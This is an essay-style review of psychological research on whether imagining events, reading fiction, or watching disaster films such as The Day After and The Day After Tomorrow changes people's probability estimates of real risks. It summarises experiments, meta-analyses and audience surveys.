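In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew. The researchers combined these at random and asked the students to imagine, for each combination, a good, bad or neutral event that could happen within five years. The next day, the students imagined half of the events four times and the other half once, and rated each event's plausibility on a scale from 1 to 5.

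*Coming to Grips With the Past* (De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) reports the second experiment, in which students recalled episodes from their own lives and imagined them turning out differently. One student, who had missed a film because a friend's credit card failed, imagined that the card had worked. The repetition schedule was the same as in the first experiment, and the researchers analysed data from 30 people.

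| What people imagined | Plausibility when imagined once that day | Plausibility when imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| A good future event | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| A bad future event | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| A neutral future event | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| A bad past event turning out better | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| A good past event turning out worse | 3.02 | 2.86 |
| A neutral past event happening differently | 3.93 | 3.86 |

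Repeatedly imagining emotional future events made them seem more plausible. The effect was stronger for bad events, where the average rise was 0.89 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, compared with 0.72 for good events. The small rise for neutral events could have been due to chance. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (2015), a brain-imaging study by the same group, also found higher plausibility ratings after more repetition (2.93 compared with 2.60).

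Repeatedly imagining altered past events made them seem less plausible, even though people found them easier to imagine and pictured them in more detail. Ease of imagining therefore can't fully explain why imagined events come to seem likely. For future events, the rise in people's plausibility ratings correlated more strongly with their rise in emotional arousal (.59) than with ease (.42).

De Brigard and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether people know what really happened. Someone who repeatedly imagines that the credit card worked also notices each time how much would have had to change for it to work. An imagined future has no true version to compare it with. In support, the researchers point out that people who repeatedly imagine a past event that never happened become more inclined to think it did, and they too have no true event to compare it with.

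On this account, a film about a technology that does not exist yet resembles an imagined future, because viewers know that the story is made up but don't know what will happen instead. Repetition should then make a bad event that stirs strong feelings seem more plausible. Once the date of a film's disaster has passed, as with the nuclear war that the *Terminator* films set in 1997, the disaster becomes more like an altered past. Experts may also be better able to compare a film with reality. A virologist who watches a laboratory film for the third time may notice more mistakes with each viewing. Repeated viewing could therefore make the film's events seem more likely to the public but less likely to the virologist.

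Neither experiment tested this directly. Participants imagined events in their own lives and rated their plausibility rather than their probability. Szpunar and Schacter chose plausibility because they feared that likelihood ratings for such odd events would all fall at the bottom of the scale. The same problem affects research on rare disasters. If a film raised someone's credence tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, the person might still tick "very unlikely" both times.

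### Supposing that something is true

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, offers a different account of why people become more confident in a possibility after imagining it. Koehler reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility. In Koehler's account, the task required them to assume temporarily that the possibility was true and see how well it fitted what they knew. They then framed the problem around that possibility, read the evidence in its light and looked for more evidence that bore on it. They paid less attention to other possibilities, so even after they dropped the assumption, the one they had worked on seemed stronger than before.

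In an early experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues (1977), participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote explanations of why a patient might later have committed suicide, say, or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still came to think it more likely. Writing an explanation may not be necessary, since Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) cite several studies in which merely specifying a future event made people think it more likely.

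Koehler's account and the availability heuristic often predict the same thing but explain it differently. The availability heuristic requires the event to become easier to bring to mind, whereas on Koehler's account any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence, even if they form no vivid image. Both accounts fit Carroll's finding that students who explained the imagined outcome were no more confident than those who only imagined it. The result with the invented disease is harder for Koehler's account to explain, because students who tried to imagine the difficult symptoms also had to suppose that they were ill. Perhaps they tried to suppose this and could not.

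To follow a film about an escaped virus, viewers have to accept for two hours that the virus has escaped, and they judge each event by whether it follows from the last. The film spends little time on alternatives, such as a laboratory where the seals hold. On Koehler's account, viewers could come away thinking an escape is more likely, even if they know the film is fiction. One obvious remedy is to imagine other outcomes too.

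Knowing that a story is false may not undo the effect. In *Intuitive Judgment and the Evaluation of Evidence*, Griffin describes an experiment in which researchers told some people that they had a high aptitude for a task and others that they had a low one, then revealed that the feedback had been random. The first group still thought they were relatively good at the task, and the second still thought they were relatively poor. Griffin suggests that people had thought of reasons for their supposed results and still believed them. Similarly, a viewer could reject a film's events but still believe its explanation of how such a disaster might happen. However, the people in the experiment believed the feedback at first, whereas filmgoers know from the start that the story is invented.

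### Detailed plots and the forecasters

Screenwriters also give reasons why one event leads to the next, and a reason can make an event seem more likely. Professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a break in American–Soviet relations when it came with an invasion of Poland. Griffin argues that the invasion let them construct a plausible causal story. Without it, they had to imagine two governments breaking off relations for no stated reason.

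None of these forecasters contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Those who rated the break alone may have been the ones in error, if they overlooked a realistic way for relations to collapse and so rated a break as too unlikely. A film might similarly remind people of a route to disaster that they had missed, but that would justify raising their estimate of the probability of disaster overall, not just of disaster by the film's route.

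Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with a scenario that could have come from a disaster film. One group of students estimated the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Another group gave a higher estimate for the probability of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

Critics have suggested that people make these errors because they misread the questions, for example by taking "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Yudkowsky describes an experiment that rules this out. The researchers offered 125 students $25 if a sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could appear only if the shorter one did. Even so, 65% chose the longer sequence,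 which looked more typical of a mostly green die.

Describing a risk more specifically can also raise what people will pay to insure against it. Business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would spend on terrorism insurance. On average, one group offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home, a second offered $13.90 for the flights both ways, and a third offered $7.44 for the whole trip. The students were asked what they would pay, not how likely an attack was, so they may not have thought terrorism more likely on the flight home. They may have found an attack on a particular flight more frightening.

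The error is real, but how often people make it depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did. Yudkowsky's statement that the fallacy has survived every attempt to disprove it is fair in that misreading does not explain the error away, but it does not mean that the fallacy is equally common under every wording.

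### Absurd numbers as starting points

Films also expose people to numbers, such as the date of a catastrophe or the share of humanity that it kills. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described *anchoring*, in which people start from a number and adjust too little from it. Participants watched them spin a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

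Anchors can influence estimates even when they could not possibly be right. In 1997, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked some people whether Mahatma Gandhi had died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he had died before or after the age of 140. The first group then estimated on average that he had died at about 50, and the second at about 67. He was actually 78. Strack and Mussweiler argued that when people consider whether Gandhi reached 140, they think of facts that fit a long life, such as pictures of him as an old man, and that these facts influence their estimate even though they reject the number. This is close to Koehler's account, since in both, people briefly entertain a claim and are left with thoughts that support it.

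Anchoring is among the best-established findings in this area. In 2014, the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known experiments across many laboratories, tested anchoring with questions such as how far San Francisco is from New York. Across 36 samples with 6,344 participants in total, the anchoring effects were among the largest the project found.

A film could therefore raise viewers' probability estimates even if they dismissed its figures as ridiculous. For example, a film in which a virus kills nine people in ten might raise their estimates of a real virus's death rate. But people in these experiments compared the anchor with the true value immediately before estimating it. Filmgoers seldom do this, and a number they half remember from last year may have no effect.

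### From the laboratory to the cinema

Several other differences make it hard to apply these experiments to fiction about technology. Most participants made up their own images, drawing on their own sense of what could happen, and Szpunar and Schacter told theirs to imagine plausible events. Film viewers see images that someone else has made, which need not be plausible. This could make a film's effect stronger, because the images take no effort to form and can be more vivid than anything viewers would have imagined, or weaker, because viewers can easily attribute the images to the film.

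Participants might also guess what the researcher expects if they are asked to imagine a Carter victory and then immediately say how likely it is. Szpunar and Schacter disguised their experiment as a memory test, and homeowners received the cable company's offer weeks after imagining the service. These precautions make the findings more convincing, but the first experiment measured plausibility and the second measured purchases.

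People also knew something about most of the events they imagined, such as the election. As with the estimates of causes of death, the effects could be larger for new technologies, but none of these experiments tested that.

In the experiment closest to watching a film, a 2010 study described by Kitzmann and Mistele, Karyn Riddle assigned students to watch television programmes that differed in how often, how recently and how vividly they showed violence. Students with the most frequent exposure to vivid violence gave higher estimates of how common crime and police immorality were. Riddle did not measure their fear of either. The effect depended on both frequency and vividness, which suggests that a single forgettable film about a laboratory accident may do little to change how likely viewers think such an accident is.

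## Experiments on what readers believe after fiction

Besides helping people picture events, fiction contains claims about the world, some stated by characters and others implied by the plot. If a scientist in a thriller says that laboratories lose dangerous samples every week, viewers may believe it, whether or not they can picture a virus escaping. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested this by putting false claims into stories and then asking readers what they believe.

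### False claims in a kidnapping story

In 1991, Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice gave people *The Kidnapping*, a short story about a student's staged kidnapping. The characters also discuss subjects that have little to do with the plot, such as whether brushing your teeth is good for your gums and whether most forms of mental illness are contagious. Half of their claims were true and half false. Readers then judged statements on the same subjects. They took longer when the story had given the false version, according to Appel and Richter's *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007).

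Slower answers suggest that the false claim interfered with what readers already knew, but not that readers came to believe it. In 1997, Prentice, Gerrig and Daniel Bailis asked students how strongly they agreed with such claims. Students agreed more with false claims after reading them in a story, but only if the story was set at a university other than their own. This seemed to mean that knowing the setting protects readers. If so, fiction about new technologies would be especially persuasive, since few viewers have been inside a high-security laboratory.

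In 1999, Christian Wheeler, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock repeated the experiment exactly, three times. Readers again became more inclined to accept the false claims, but where the story took place no longer made a difference. The main effect has therefore been replicated exactly, which is true of few of the experiments on imagining events.

The design also meets two of the standards for calling a shift in belief a distortion, because it has a control group and uses plainly false claims, such as that exercise weakens the heart. But it measures agreement rather than credence. A reader who moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" has become less sure that the claim is false, but the scale doesn't show by how many percentage points.

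### Absorbed readers

Absorption in a story might lead readers to accept claims they would dispute in an advertisement. Psychologists call this absorption *transportation*. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a blend of attention, imagery and feeling in which readers lose touch with some of what they know about the real world. They suggest three ways it could change beliefs. Absorbed readers may argue less with the story, treat its events more like personal experience, and grow fond of the characters and so give more weight to what happens to them.

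To measure transportation, Green and Brock wrote 15 statements that readers rate from 1 to 7, so totals range from 15 to 105. Agreeing with a statement such as "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative" lowers the score. They adapted their main test story, "Murder at the Mall", from a true account in Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*. In the story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. When Green and Brock replaced the murder with a clown blowing bubbles, the average score fell from 74 to 62.

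In the first experiment, 97 students read the murder story and answered questions about psychiatric patients and about whether the world is just. Unusually for this field, they also estimated how often fatal stabbings happen. For an Ohio mall, they chose from eight options running from once every 50 years to once a week, and for the whole United States they chose from another eight. On the two questions together, the more absorbed readers scored 11.35 and the less absorbed 10.26, a difference of about one step on one question. Two further experiments found smaller differences in the same direction, and only the result from the larger experiment (274 people) was reliable by itself.

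These figures compare absorbed readers with less absorbed ones, not readers with non-readers. People who already thought violence was common might have found the story more gripping. To check this, Green and Brock asked another 50 people for their views several weeks before they read it. Those earlier views did not predict absorption, but absorption predicted how much people's views changed. However, the changes they report concern psychiatric patients and justice, not the frequency of stabbings. In a fourth experiment, with a different story, they gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed, and those readers agreed less with what the story implied. So absorption probably contributes to persuasion, but the evidence that it raises estimates of how often a danger occurs is weaker.

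### Whether the word "fiction" protects readers

Knowing that a disaster film is fiction may not limit its influence on viewers. Green and Brock told some of their readers that the murder story came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine, with a layout to match. The two groups were equally absorbed and gave similar answers. About a third of the readers could not correctly say afterwards which kind of text they had read. Among the 63 who could, those who knew it was fiction gave slightly higher estimates of violence, the opposite of what we would expect if the label protected them. That was one difference among several comparisons, so it may have been chance.

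Researchers often cite *Fact versus fiction labeling* (2006) on this question, although its 392 students read a speech rather than a story. Some were told that the speech was real, and others that a dramatist had invented it. Students who did not usually enjoy hard thinking examined the speech more critically when they thought it was real, at least when its subject did not affect them much. Calling something fiction may therefore reduce the checking people would otherwise do. However, the speech was no more persuasive when it was labeled real than when it was labeled invented.

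A harder test is to tell readers that a story is a lie. In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Malečkar gave 186 British adults either a short version of the murder story or an unrelated story by the same author. They introduced the murder story as non-fiction, fiction, or a fake whose author had falsely claimed it was true. Participants then rated statements about psychiatric patients from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning they saw patients as more dangerous.

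| Story and introduction | Readers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated story | 70 | 3.90 |
| Murder story as non-fiction | 36 | 4.79 |
| Murder story as fiction | 40 | 4.94 |
| Murder story as a fake | 40 | 4.46 |

The fiction label made no reliable difference. The fake label reduced the story's effect by about half compared with the fiction label, but readers who believed the story was fabricated still thought worse of psychiatric patients than people who had read something else. People understood the labels. When Appel and Malečkar asked 135 students what they expected from each kind of story, the students trusted news most, fiction less and fakes least.

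One of the statements was that patients who live in an institution should be allowed out during the day. Answers to it reflect policy support as well as any judgment of danger, and nobody estimated the chance of an attack. Readers also had some reason to ignore the fiction label. Even knowing that this murder was invented, a reader could reasonably think that a realistic story shows what is possible. But it would be a mistake to conclude from one case, real or invented, that such murders are common.

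### What happens after a few weeks

Someone forming an opinion about gene editing may have seen a film about it months earlier. General theories of persuasion predict that the film's influence will have faded by then, because people who are enjoying a story do not think hard about its claims, and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. Appel and Richter thought a story might instead become more persuasive with time, which psychologists call a *sleeper effect*. A reader who knows that a claim comes from a story has a reason to discount it, but may later forget its source while still remembering the claim.

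They tested this with a German version of *The Kidnapping*, which they moved to Heidelberg and gave a love story. It contained 16 claims, half of them false, and a second version made the true claims false and the false ones true. Of the 81 participants, 58 read one of these versions and 23 read part of an unrelated novel. Half rated their agreement with the claims on a 9-point scale immediately, and the other half two weeks later.

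Readers of the false claims agreed with the truth less than the control group, who had read the novel. The difference was 0.34 points immediately after reading and 0.61 points after two weeks. True claims had no reliable effect, presumably because readers already believed them. At first, readers were less sure of their answers about subjects on which the story had misled them, but after two weeks they were about as sure as the control group. Readers who enjoyed thinking hard were misled as much as the others.

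This evidence for growth is weak. The statistically significant result was that the gap between true and false claims widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points. The change for the false claims alone is small enough relative to its margin of error that it could be due to chance. Appel and Richter did not test whether readers had forgotten where the claims came from, and suggested that reminding them of the source might remove the effect.

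Later work suggests that a story's influence does not usually grow over time. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies that compared a story with another kind of message, such as a brochure, both immediately and up to 180 days later. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, an increase that could easily be due to chance. However, this comparison can't show whether the stories' own influence grew, because both kinds of message could have gained or lost influence together.

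*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. It pooled experiments on films, television and radio that compared people who received a story with people who received no message or an unrelated one. The average effect was 0.27 standard deviations immediately and 0.20 after a delay. These two averages come from different studies, so differences in subject or setting could hide a change over time. But some studies measured the effect both early and late, and almost all of those found that it declined. It seems that a story can influence people for weeks or months, but that its influence usually weakens. Factual claims planted in a story could be an exception, because people easily forget where they came from, but the evidence for that comes mainly from 58 readers of one story.

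### How large the average effect is

The most cited estimate comes from *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016). Braddock and Dillard pooled 37 studies of beliefs, with 7,376 participants, and found a correlation (*r*) of .17 between receiving a story and believing what it implied. A correlation of 0 would mean that stories had no effect, and 1 would mean that they completely determined what people believed.

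If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of .17 means that a randomly chosen person who received the story has about a 60% chance of holding a belief closer to the story's than a randomly chosen person who did not receive it. If the story had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Pooled estimate | What the studies compared and measured | Size | How often the person who received the story is closer to its view |
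|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | Story against control, beliefs | *r* = .17 | 60% |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Film, television or radio story against no message or an unrelated one, beliefs | 0.32 standard deviations | 59% |
| *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* | Health story against other health message; attitudes, intentions and behaviour | *r* = .063 | 54% |
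| Oschatz and Marker | Story against other message, beliefs immediately afterwards | 0.02 standard deviations | 51% |

The lower two estimates are smaller partly because they measure something different. In *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which covers 25 studies and 9,330 people, Shen, Sheer and Li (2015) found that stories added very little to the effect of an ordinary health message, and that printed stories added nothing reliable. The upper two estimates compare a story with no relevant message, which is closer to the position of a filmgoer who would otherwise not have thought about the subject.

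An effect of this size would change probability estimates only modestly. Suppose that people who have not seen a certain film put the probability of a laboratory escape at 10% on average, and that two-thirds of them answer between 5% and 15%. A film with the effect that Braddock and Dillard found would raise the average to just under 12%. It could not move a typical viewer from 2% to 30%, although a few people could change their estimates much more than the average.

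Many of the stories in these studies were true, so the averages may not apply to fiction. Braddock and Dillard describe their results on this point as mixed. According to a summary in The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?*, true stories had a significant effect on beliefs and fictional stories did not, while the reverse was true for attitudes. A non-significant result does not prove that fiction has no effect on beliefs, and there is no obvious reason why invented stories would change people's feelings about a subject such as smoking but not their beliefs about it. Still, the analysis does not support citing .17 as the effect of fiction on beliefs.

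Oschatz and Marker's figures for fiction are similarly uncertain. In delayed tests, the effect of fictional stories was 0.08 standard deviations larger than that of other messages, but the margin of error just included zero. Rahmani and colleagues found a clearer effect. Programmes made mainly to entertain changed people by 0.24 standard deviations, almost exactly as much as programmes designed to persuade (0.23). But the 0.24 figure combines beliefs with attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

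The setting seems to matter more than the purpose. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations in laboratories but 0.11 in field experiments, where people watched or listened in more natural conditions. The field result could be due to chance. Field experiments also tended to test different kinds of programme, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. Even so, someone half-watching a film at home is probably influenced less than a student who has to watch it for a study.

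*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude* (2015), another pooled analysis of health messages, found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more effect on intentions. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, reviewed 30 earlier reviews and found mixed results when studies compared stories with statistics, but an advantage for stories over other controls. This is mildly encouraging for someone who wants accurate credences, because it suggests that a good base rate, where there is one, can change a belief at least as much as a story can.

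### Stories that changed nothing, or only some things

In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (2018), Nera, Pantazi and Klein tested whether watching an episode of *The X-Files*, a television series in which the government hides the truth about aliens, made people more inclined to believe real-world conspiracy theories. They expected that it would, but found no such effect in either of two studies. In the first, 37 people answered questions about conspiracies after the episode and 41 answered them before it. The second had 166 participants. An analysis of both studies together strongly favoured the conclusion that the episode did not increase belief.

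This is compatible with the experiments with *The Kidnapping* because the tasks differ. A reader who has just seen a false claim about exercise meets nearly the same claim in the questionnaire. A viewer of *The X-Files* would have to generalize from an invented plot about particular officials to real governments. That kind of generalization matters most for technological risk, since a viewer who accepts that a virus escaped in a film must make a much larger inference to conclude that real laboratories are likely to let one escape.

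Nera and colleagues also found that people who were already inclined to believe in conspiracies enjoyed the episode more because they found it more plausible. A survey might therefore find more conspiracy believers among the programme's fans even if the programme had never changed anyone's mind.

Dystopian fiction, set in oppressive imaginary societies, affected some judgments but not others. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments in which people read an extract from a novel and watched scenes from its film adaptation. Participants then used a slider from 0 (never) to 100 (always) to rate how far various actions are justified if people see their government as unjust.

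The first experiment involved 272 American adults. Those who received *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers rebel against a cruel elite, gave armed rebellion an average rating of 22. Those who received *Divergent*, another story of rebellion, gave it 24, and those who received nothing gave it 13. In the second experiment, with 408 students, the average was 31 for those who received *The Hunger Games* and 22 for those who received nothing. Jones and Paris say in Good Authority that violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no such political theme, did not significantly raise support for violence. This suggests that the theme of rebellion mattered, not just the sight of fighting.

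In the third experiment, 293 students received *The Hunger Games*, news reports of real protests in Thailand, or nothing. Their ratings for armed rebellion were 29, 23 and 24, respectively. The 5-point difference between the *Hunger Games* group and the group that received nothing could be due to chance, but Jones and Paris found that support for violent protest was reliably higher in the *Hunger Games* group than in the news group. Across all three experiments together, *The Hunger Games* raised the rating for armed rebellion by 7 points.

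But it did not lower trust in politicians, although people often accuse dystopian fiction of making audiences cynical. The average trust score was 39 with the story and 37 without it. Agreement that democracy needs open debate rose slightly. In the third experiment, the students also rated how effective violent action is, and those given the story did not rate it reliably higher than those given nothing. The story thus changed a moral judgment more clearly than beliefs about how the world works. Nobody asked how likely the United States was to become a dictatorship, so the results do not show that dystopian fiction makes dystopia seem more probable.

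In a 2023 review summarised by The Decision Lab, Edgar Dubourg and Nicolas Baumard found mixed evidence on whether fiction changes beliefs, and concluded that we should assume it has no effect until clearer evidence appears. That goes too far as a general rule, because readers of *The Kidnapping* accepted false claims in the original study, in three exact replications and in a German adaptation. The assumption is easier to defend for broad beliefs like those that *The X-Files* did not change, and these are closer to a belief that a technology is dangerous.

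### How rarely anyone asked for a probability

Most experiments in this literature measured agreement, attitudes or intentions, and few asked how often a danger occurs. Green and Brock asked this about stabbings, but people chose from a list instead of giving a number. The appendix to *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment* sorts results into beliefs, attitudes, intentions, behaviour, norms and priorities, with no separate category for probability. A "belief" in such an analysis can concern anything from a fact about vaccines to one's ability to quit smoking.

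Studies of "risk perception" often have the same problem, even though they sound more relevant. In *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) pooled studies of environmental messages and found that stories increased perceived risk, especially on video. Higher perceived risk, like greater concern or dread, does not necessarily mean that people think the harm is more likely.

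The experiments also had little to do with new technology. Most of those that Rahmani and colleagues pooled were about health or prejudice. Two of the closest to a technological disaster used films. One showed 627 people either clips from *Contagion*, a film about a deadly pandemic, or plain information about influenza. The other used *Hell*, a German film set after a climate catastrophe. Both tested whether films could promote useful attitudes and behaviour, such as protecting oneself from influenza or caring for the environment.

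The experiments show little sign of deflation. Readers of the kidnapping and murder stories were no less inclined to accept what the stories implied than people who had not read them, and even readers who thought the murder story was a fake shifted their beliefs towards it. But these stories described events that are not absurd, such as a stabbing in a shopping mall and a conversation about toothbrushing. A story about self-copying machines that eat the planet might have a different effect.

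## Audiences surveyed before and after disaster films

Researchers can decide who sees a film in a laboratory, but elsewhere people choose for themselves, often after weeks of trailers and news coverage, and researchers can only question them before and afterwards. Some of these surveys asked directly how probable the danger was. They concern *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 cinema film about climate change.

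### Nuclear war on television

The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* to about 100 million people on 20 November 1983. The film follows families in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. An ABC executive had the idea after watching *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes the weeks of argument before the broadcast. Campaigners for a nuclear weapons freeze organised viewing parties, conservatives warned of public hysteria, and some psychiatrists said that nobody should watch alone. Help lines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet that night.

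Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people at home two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and the same people again afterwards. Their estimates of the probability of a nuclear war changed substantially. After the broadcast, they also thought they were less likely to survive such a war, had less desire to survive it and felt less able to help prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to intend to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

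Many of the changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. Suppose the average estimate of the probability of nuclear war moved by 10 percentage points among viewers and by 8 among everyone else. If the two groups would otherwise have changed equally, watching the film accounts for only 2 of the viewers' 10 points, and something that reached both groups must account for the other 8.

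Schofield and Pavelchak attribute part of the change to the controversy around the film, which was hard to avoid. Members of one campaign group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. But non-viewers could also have changed their minds because of other news, such as the arms talks that had stalled over new American missiles in West Germany. Or they could have talked to friends who had watched the film, in which case some of the 8 points would be an indirect effect of the film.

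Other researchers found much less change. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before the film and some after it. The film did not transform views of nuclear war or defence, but it unexpectedly helped President Ronald Reagan, as people rallied round their leader. William Adams, a member of the same team, later polled people before and after *Amerika*, a series about a Soviet takeover of the United States. Policy support barely changed, with 45% saying military spending was too high before the series and 42% of those who watched it saying so afterwards (EPPC, 1987).

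The results for *The Day After* may differ because the teams took their first measurements at different times. By the evening of the broadcast, Americans had already heard weeks of argument about the film. If this publicity had changed their views, the "before" sample used by Crossen and colleagues would already have reflected the change. Schofield and Pavelchak started two weeks earlier, so they had a better chance of detecting any such change.

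According to Overpeck, *Time* magazine reported a poll suggesting that people thought nuclear war less likely after watching the film, and were more supportive of Reagan's nuclear policies. If people judged the likelihood of war only by how easily they could picture one, they should have thought it more likely. But expectations of war had plenty of room to fall, since three-quarters of Americans in a late 1981 poll had expected a nuclear war within a few years. Straight after the film, Secretary of State George Shultz also reassured viewers on ABC that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable" and that American policy had rested on this for decades. Some viewers may have concluded that leaders would take care to avoid a war they knew would be terrible.

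### One climate film in three countries

*The Day After Tomorrow* starts from a real scientific question, whether global warming could shut down the ocean circulation that carries warm water into the North Atlantic. In the film, the circulation shuts down almost at once, tornadoes wreck Los Angeles, a huge wave floods Manhattan, and a new ice age begins. In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) rated the shutdown as contested but possible, and the ice age as very improbable or false.

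American researchers expected the film *The Day After Tomorrow* to change how likely and how severe people thought the effects of climate change would be, according to a National Science Foundation grant summary (2004). *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) surveyed the American public a week before the film's release and again four weeks later. The later survey included extra filmgoers to allow comparison with people who had not seen the film. In a later essay about the study, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports that filmgoers were more concerned about global warming and thought several of its effects more likely. They were also more likely to believe that it could bring on an ice age.

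In Britain, *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) surveyed people at a Norwich cinema during the week after the film opened there. Filmgoers completed nearly identical questionnaires before and straight after the film. Afterwards, they thought they were slightly less likely to experience climate change in their own lifetimes, but they were slightly more concerned about it.

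Reusswig and colleagues, at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, used the same method in six German cities. After the film, the share of viewers who called climate change "very probable" fell by 16 percentage points, and most of those who left that category moved to "rather probable". The researchers had expected the film to make climate change seem more probable.

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
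|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Leiserowitz | Lowe and colleagues | Reusswig and colleagues |
| Comparison | Viewers with non-viewers | The same 301 viewers before and after | The same 1,118 viewers before and after |
| Timing of the later answers | About three weeks after release | Straight after the film | Straight after the film, with 101 people questioned again about four weeks later |
| Probability question | Whether global warming is likely to cause more intense weather in the next 50 years | How likely people are to experience climate change in their lifetime | How probable global climate change is, with no time limit |
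| Answers about probability | Likely: over 80% of viewers, 72% of non-viewers | 5.55 before, 5.32 after, on a scale from 1 to 8 | "Very probable": 41.8% before, 25.7% after |
| Concern or perceived danger | Concerned: 83% of viewers, 72% of non-viewers | 4.20 before, 4.39 after, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Danger to humanity unchanged, danger to Germany higher |

The changes among British viewers were small. Judged likelihood fell by 0.13 standard deviations and concern rose by 0.21, though neither change is likely to be due to chance. Most people (61%) rated their concern the same both times, while 26% rated it higher and 12% lower. Viewers also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which are unrelated to the plot. This looks more like general unease about the environment than a new judgment about the climate.

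In Germany, 28% of people gave a lower probability after the film and 11% gave a higher one. Random changes in people's answers can't easily explain this difference, because they would roughly cancel out. Even so, 89% thought climate change very or rather probable after the film, compared with 91% before.

Climate change was already under way in 2004, so the Germans who became less sure of it moved away from the evidence. This is a mild case of deflation. The question about danger to Germany would not have revealed it, because the answers to that question rose.

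### Why the results point in different directions

The American results may not contradict the European ones, because Leiserowitz compared viewers with non-viewers rather than comparing viewers' opinions before and after the film. People who already took climate change seriously may have been more likely to see it. If so, viewers could have become less convinced during the film and still been more convinced than non-viewers afterward.

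The German figures show how comparing different groups of people can mislead. Reusswig and colleagues cite a representative survey in which 85% of Germans were totally or rather convinced that climate change would happen. Among their own viewers, the share was 6 points above that figure before the film and 4 points above it afterward. Someone who had seen only the survey figure and the after-film figure might have concluded that the film raised belief, when the share of convinced viewers had fallen by 2 points. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the exact gaps between them mean little.

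Leiserowitz reports that the differences between American viewers and non-viewers remained after controlling for demographic and political factors. These controls help, but two people of the same age and party can still differ in how much they worry about the climate. Comparing the whole country before and after the release would not have established the film's effect either, because only about 10% of Americans saw it. Even if the film had raised viewers' answers by 8 points, the national figure would have risen by less than 1 point.

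The wording of the questions may also have mattered. Americans answered a question about intense weather, which the film shows at length, while Germans answered one about climate change in general. When Reusswig and colleagues asked which consequences of climate change were most dangerous, the share choosing waves of cold rose by 20 points after the film, and the share choosing rising seas rose by 11. Fewer people chose heat and drought, which the film leaves out. That question measured perceived danger rather than probability, but the results are consistent with people answering with whatever came to mind most easily.

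A film could therefore make viewers think the disaster it shows is more likely and the broader danger less likely. American viewers' greater belief in a coming ice age looks like inflation, if the film caused it, because the evidence for one was so weak. The Germans' greater doubt about climate change was deflation. Both effects could occur in the same viewer, and a single question about "the risk" would not distinguish them.

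The British result is harder to interpret because Lowe and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their results, the question is about experiencing climate change within one's lifetime, but in their summary, the fall is in the perceived likelihood of extreme events that climate change might cause. A viewer who decided that Manhattan would not freeze overnight could reasonably think extreme events less likely without becoming less sure that the climate was changing.

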